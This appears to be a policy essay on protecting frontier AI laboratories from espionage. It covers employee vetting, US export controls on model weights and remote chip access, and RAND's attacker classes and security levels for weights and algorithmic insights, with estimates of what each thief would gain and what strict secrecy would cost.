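Continuous checks matter more than checks at hiring. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, three years before a Beijing start-up offered him a job, so a background check at hiring could not have found the offer. A later check on his business ties might have. But some of the usual warning signs, such as regular travel to China, also fit people who visit their parents there. If a laboratory applied them mechanically, vetting could exclude nearly as many Chinese researchers as a ban would.

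California law is another obstacle. A company that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

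The federal government could keep such assessments to itself and send the company only a recommendation. President Trump had allowed for this on 5 June, a week before the order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and testing models together as possible forms of help.

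The memorandum does not require any company to vet anyone or set a standard for doing so. It also leaves open what happens to an employee the government does not recommend. If the employee needs controlled technology, the company may still have to apply for an individual licence, and the employee cannot do the work in the meantime. Exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for China. US policy is also to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with Chinese nationals, so a laboratory might have to keep its Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests altogether.

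### From weights to chips

The June order was the second of three recent attempts to bring AI under export controls in a new way. Each restricted something different.

| Measure | What needed a licence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporting the unpublished weights of very large models | Never enforced, rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Any foreign person's access to two named models | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
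| Remote-access rule, 19 November 2026 | Supplying chips to data centres that give Chinese and certain other companies a lot of compute | In force |

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list for the first time, as category 4E091. It covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, and required a licence for every foreign country. Training computation can be estimated at six operations per token for each weight the model uses. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about three times as much computation as V3, or a tenth of the threshold, and DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the frontier. A model can therefore be very capable and stay well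 below the threshold, and more models will do so as methods improve.

The control would also have done little to prevent theft, since thieves would have ignored it. It would mainly have affected legal transfers, such as a laboratory storing its weights in a foreign data centre, where they might be easier to steal. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it planned to rescind the rule.

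The rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule came another eighteen months later. It removed 4E091 and replaced the worldwide chip controls with narrower ones, the most novel of which concerns remote access. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

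A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. A TPP of twelve million is therefore equal to about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. The servers that four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 would have held about 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. That is well over the limit if the chips were in the H100's class.

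At one data centre just under the limit, the 2.788 million chip hours DeepSeek used for V3 would take about five months, and a run of V4 Pro's size would take more than a year. The limit makes it hard to train a new frontier model on rented foreign chips, though a company could still repeat an older one. It hinders learning less, because small trial runs do not need to share one machine. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres only if they are linked, so a company might run its trials at several separate ones.

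The rule covers operators as well as suppliers, so a data centre that already provides this much compute to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. It also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre doesn't give them enough information, they must assume the worst about that ownership, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipping the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the recipient is American-owned.

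The bureau had advised that providing computing power is not an export, so this rule may face the same legal challenge as the Anthropic order. Congress had still not passed the bill on remote access. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may change the rule afterwards.

The government kept controls on chips and dropped the one on weights, as if compute were the main thing Chinese developers lack. That fits the history of DeepSeek, whose founder said the chip ban was his problem. But the officials who wrote the rule may have had other reasons. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a way around existing restrictions. Chips are also easier to control, since regulators can count them and Nvidia sells most of them. The Trump administration had also promised to abolish the whole Diffusion Rule, whatever it thought of the part on weights.

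The government also had no single view. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Five months earlier, Lutnick had described the danger as the use of a finished model. The two positions are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service may need only a model to use, while a company that wants to build a successor needs chips. Neither measure controls the training methods that pass between researchers.

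With 4E091 gone, an American laboratory no longer needs a licence to send its weights abroad merely because of how much computation was used to train them. Other restrictions still apply to particular recipients and uses, and the department can send another letter like the one Anthropic received. Otherwise the laboratories decide where to keep their weights and which employees can access them.

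## What laboratories should protect first: RAND's plans for weights and for insights

RAND has published two plans to help laboratories decide how to guard their secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* came out in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, covers techniques and design know-how, some of which exist only in conversation or in a researcher's head. Both plans set out what it would probably take to keep a given secret from a given kind of attacker, but neither tells a laboratory which of its secrets deserve protection.

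### Five attackers and five levels

Both plans use the same five classes of attacker, which RAND defined by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Class | Team | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited training | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
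| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class describes a kind of operation, and one state can run several kinds. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful in class 5, the strongest. A laboratory therefore faces a class 5 attack only if some state counts that laboratory's secrets among its top priorities.

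Stealing a model looks cheap compared with training one. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A class 4 operation would cost at most about an eighth as much as training GPT-4 and a twentieth as much as training Gemini Ultra.

Each class has a matching security level. A laboratory at level 3, for example, can probably stop a class 3 attack. RAND words level 5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top operations. The levels are cumulative, and those for insights assume that the laboratory already protects its weights to a suitable level, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

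### Why weights came first

For the 2024 plan, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It focused on weights partly because they combine the chip time, the data and the methods in one file, and partly because that file is easier to guard than most other secrets. The file is so large that a laboratory has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy being sent out. At 10 megabits a second, 1,000 GB would take more than nine days to send.

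Most people and programs that use a model don't need unrestricted access to its weights, so a laboratory can let them use it through an interface that answers requests without handing over the weights. From RAND's security level 2 upwards, the laboratory keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, which blocks many kinds of attack.

Insights offer few such advantages. Fifty thousand lines of code, at 40 characters a line, take up about 2 MB, and a 1,000 GB weight file is 500,000 times that size. The same insight may also exist in design documents, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so guarding one copy does little to protect the others.

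### What makes an insight easy to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their plan largely on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by worksheet. They judged how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker and how well each security level would stop it. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers to find where a level was too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts individually and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum for comments.

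Most of the panel members were security specialists, and only one was an AI researcher. The ratings are informed opinions about what attackers could do, not counts of actual attacks.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how hard an insight is to steal:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a short idea but not a large body of software.
- **Access.** Every engineer who needs a method to do their job is another person who might reveal it.
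- **Location.** A method that exists only in one team's notes gives a thief fewer openings than one that also appears in code, slides and internal messages.
- **Visibility from outside.** Competitors could see from a product that a model reasons at length before answering, whereas a small training trick may leave no visible trace.

An insight is also worth more to a thief if it works on many kinds of model and chip, and if nobody else is likely to discover it soon. The advantage it gives can last from a few weeks to years. The most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism, are not reliably harder to steal.

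The plan lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Thieves may run their own code on the laboratory's systems, misuse someone's login, break the system that controls access or get around it. They may exploit weaknesses specific to AI, recruit or deceive people, intercept data, get physical access to equipment, or go through a supplier. The 2024 plan contained 38 of these routes. Five of the six new routes involve people or what someone might see or overhear.

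The experts worried most about leaks through people. They thought employees who let something slip at a conference or among friends were a major risk that technical controls could not remove. Only three of the twenty experts specialised in attacks through people, so the finding doesn't simply reflect the panel's specialisms. It fits Linwei Ding's theft from Google, but not the hacking of the data supplier Mercor.

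The experts also thought that even a class 1 attacker could exploit some failures, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. A laboratory should fix these before buying elaborate protection against spies.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count tacit knowledge as a form of insight, but a laboratory cannot protect it the way it protects other forms. Exit procedures and confidentiality agreements can cover what a departing researcher might tell others, but not the researcher's judgement.

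### What each thief would gain

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but an insight is useful mainly to a thief who can train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights are worth more than any single model, because an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Invented figures help to compare the value of weights and insights. Suppose a laboratory has a method that doubles what each dollar of training compute achieves, and nobody else will discover it for two years. Anyone who could apply it perfectly would gain the equivalent of two years of their own training budget. Suppose also that the laboratory's latest model cost $1 billion to train and that its weights are worth the same amount.

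A criminal group has no training budget, so it would gain nothing by using the method itself. It would gain much more from the weights, although running them takes money and some skill. A cheap technique for improving finished models would be an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use such insights to strengthen models that anyone can download. A short description of such a technique might be more useful to a criminal group than several terabytes of weights it would struggle to run.

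A middle power that spends $50 million a year on training would gain at most $100 million from the method, a tenth of the assumed $1 billion value of the weights, so it should prefer the weights however good its engineers are. But $1 billion is too high if the best open model is almost as good. If the stolen weights were worth only $50 million more than that model, the middle power should prefer the method, provided its engineers could achieve more than half of the possible saving.

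A rival state whose developers together spend $5 billion a year would gain up to $10 billion. It should prefer the method if its engineers could achieve just over a tenth of that gain. If the developers already have a model almost as good as the stolen one, the fraction needed is even smaller.

### If missing skill is a strong brake or a weak one

Missing know-how strongly affects how much of that gain a thief can achieve. A team with the documents but no experience might waste so much compute that it saves almost nothing if know-how is a strong brake, or get most of the benefit within months if it is a weak one.

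| Attacker | More useful theft if the brake is strong | More useful theft if the brake is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Weights | Weights, or a cheap way to improve an open model |
| Middle power | Weights | Weights, or insights if an open model is nearly as good |
| Rival state | Weights | Insights |

Unwritten know-how may slow some attackers more than others. Zhipu got DeepSeek's attention method to work in GLM-5, but the Swiss Apertus team had to abandon one-byte training. Both had DeepSeek's published explanations, so the difference probably reflects experience and time. A state with several experienced laboratories would therefore tend to belong in the right-hand column, and a state starting its first large project in the left-hand column.

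A weak brake also makes an insight less worth guarding in one respect, because if skilled teams are common, one of them may soon discover the method independently. If this happens after six months instead of two years, the rival state's possible gain falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, and its engineers would need to achieve 40 per cent of that gain before the method was worth more than the weights. Laboratories should therefore most carefully protect insights that a skilled team could use but would be unlikely to discover itself.

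Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That makes sense for a laboratory mainly worried about someone running its model, but it would be a poor choice for one mainly worried about a competent rival state, because level 2 stops opportunistic hackers but not insiders or intelligence agencies.

Even that laboratory should protect its weights first, since a rival that steals them gets a working model and perhaps some of the methods too. How much unwritten know-how slows the spread of frontier AI matters more for deciding how much protection to add for insights, and the upper levels of that protection are expensive.

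### What the top levels cost

The main defence of insights is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At level 2, this just means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the laboratory sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, bans personal devices for AI research, and uses software to look for unusual employee behaviour. It also controls copying between programs, the method Ding used to take Google's documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice these limits, but note that defence contractors already work under similar ones.

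Level 4 would require employees to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review, and work remotely only from approved places. The laboratory would also keep the networks that handle its most sensitive methods off the internet and ban AI coding assistants that run on anyone else's machines.

At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on the protected insights would take place in isolated buildings. Staff would need a government clearance or an equivalent, which could exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. The measures also include living quarters on site. A laboratory would probably need government help and several years to build such a place.

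Many researchers would object that this secrecy slows the laboratory's own work. An AI researcher often has to combine ideas about data, model design and training, and level 5 would put those ideas in different compartments. It would also limit the laboratory's AI tools. An assistant that can search all the company's code is more useful than one restricted to a single team's, but it might reveal one compartment's secrets to another.

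Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these drawbacks without estimating them, but a simple calculation shows how much they could matter. If secrecy slowed a laboratory's research by 10 per cent for two years, it would lose 2.4 months of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models trail American ones by six and a half months, so the loss would be more than a third of the lead. A slowdown of 25 per cent would lose the laboratory six months, nearly the whole lead. The security would be justified only if the thefts it prevented would have helped the rival by more than the laboratory lost.

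The workshop experts disagreed more about whether strong security was worth its cost than about the facts. Those who wanted it generally accepted that it would cost a lot, and those who stressed the costs generally accepted that the threat was real. The experts also split by profession over measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Most of those with an intelligence background thought these measures essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The panel included one AI researcher, so the people who would have to work under the rules had little say.

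Tacit know-how strengthens the case against the top security levels, because compartments would keep colleagues from learning from each other's failures, as secrecy did in the biological weapons programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. If such know-how greatly slows the spread of frontier AI, tight secrecy does the most harm to a laboratory's own learning while protecting documents that are of little use to a thief.

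If most methods can be written down, secrecy disrupts a laboratory's work less, because the laboratory can give another team written instructions for only the part of a method that team needs. Secrecy also protects more, because stolen documents would be more useful to a rival.

Laboratories may have to choose before they know which of these is closer to the truth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any laboratory that might need the higher levels to start planning buildings, staff checks and secure suppliers now, because it could not arrange them quickly later. Planning is a small burden compared with working under the restrictions, so a laboratory could plan now and still let its researchers talk to each other for the time being.

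### What laboratories have reached, and what Congress has asked

Laboratories disclose little about their security, partly because details would help attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many have probably adopted the measures in levels 1 and 2, but they did not inspect any company.

Anthropic has given one of the more specific accounts of its security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter standard with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, a group close to RAND's class 3. One control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which relies on the weights file being large. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models that pass certain danger thresholds, but this does not show which levels the company has reached.

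On 29 April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) described their concern that employees with ties to China could get access to the most advanced American systems. The letter asked how the companies detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

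Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for a description of their defences. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, few thefts of weights are known, but reports of distillation are common.

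The known cases are also mild. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, LLaMA, which Meta was already sharing with researchers, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral. But a state that stole weights would try to hide it, and a company that found out might prefer not to announce it, so the short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Khanna's letters could help show how common they are, if the companies answer fully.

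Khanna warned that if a hostile group stole a model, it could endanger all of humanity, and that if China stole one, it could instantly erase America's lead. The first warning fits the ranking above, since a group that cannot train a model has the most to gain from stealing one, though the danger depends on the model. The second goes too far, because China would still need chips to run the model widely and skill to build a successor.

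Thieves may also have less reason to break in while they can learn so much from a model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. RAND's 2024 plan did not cover misuse of the services a laboratory sells to the public, and even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent such misuse.

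The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. By Alper's account, Khanna's letters were about weights and the defences around them, so even complete answers might reveal little about methods that have leaked through conversation or through departing employees.
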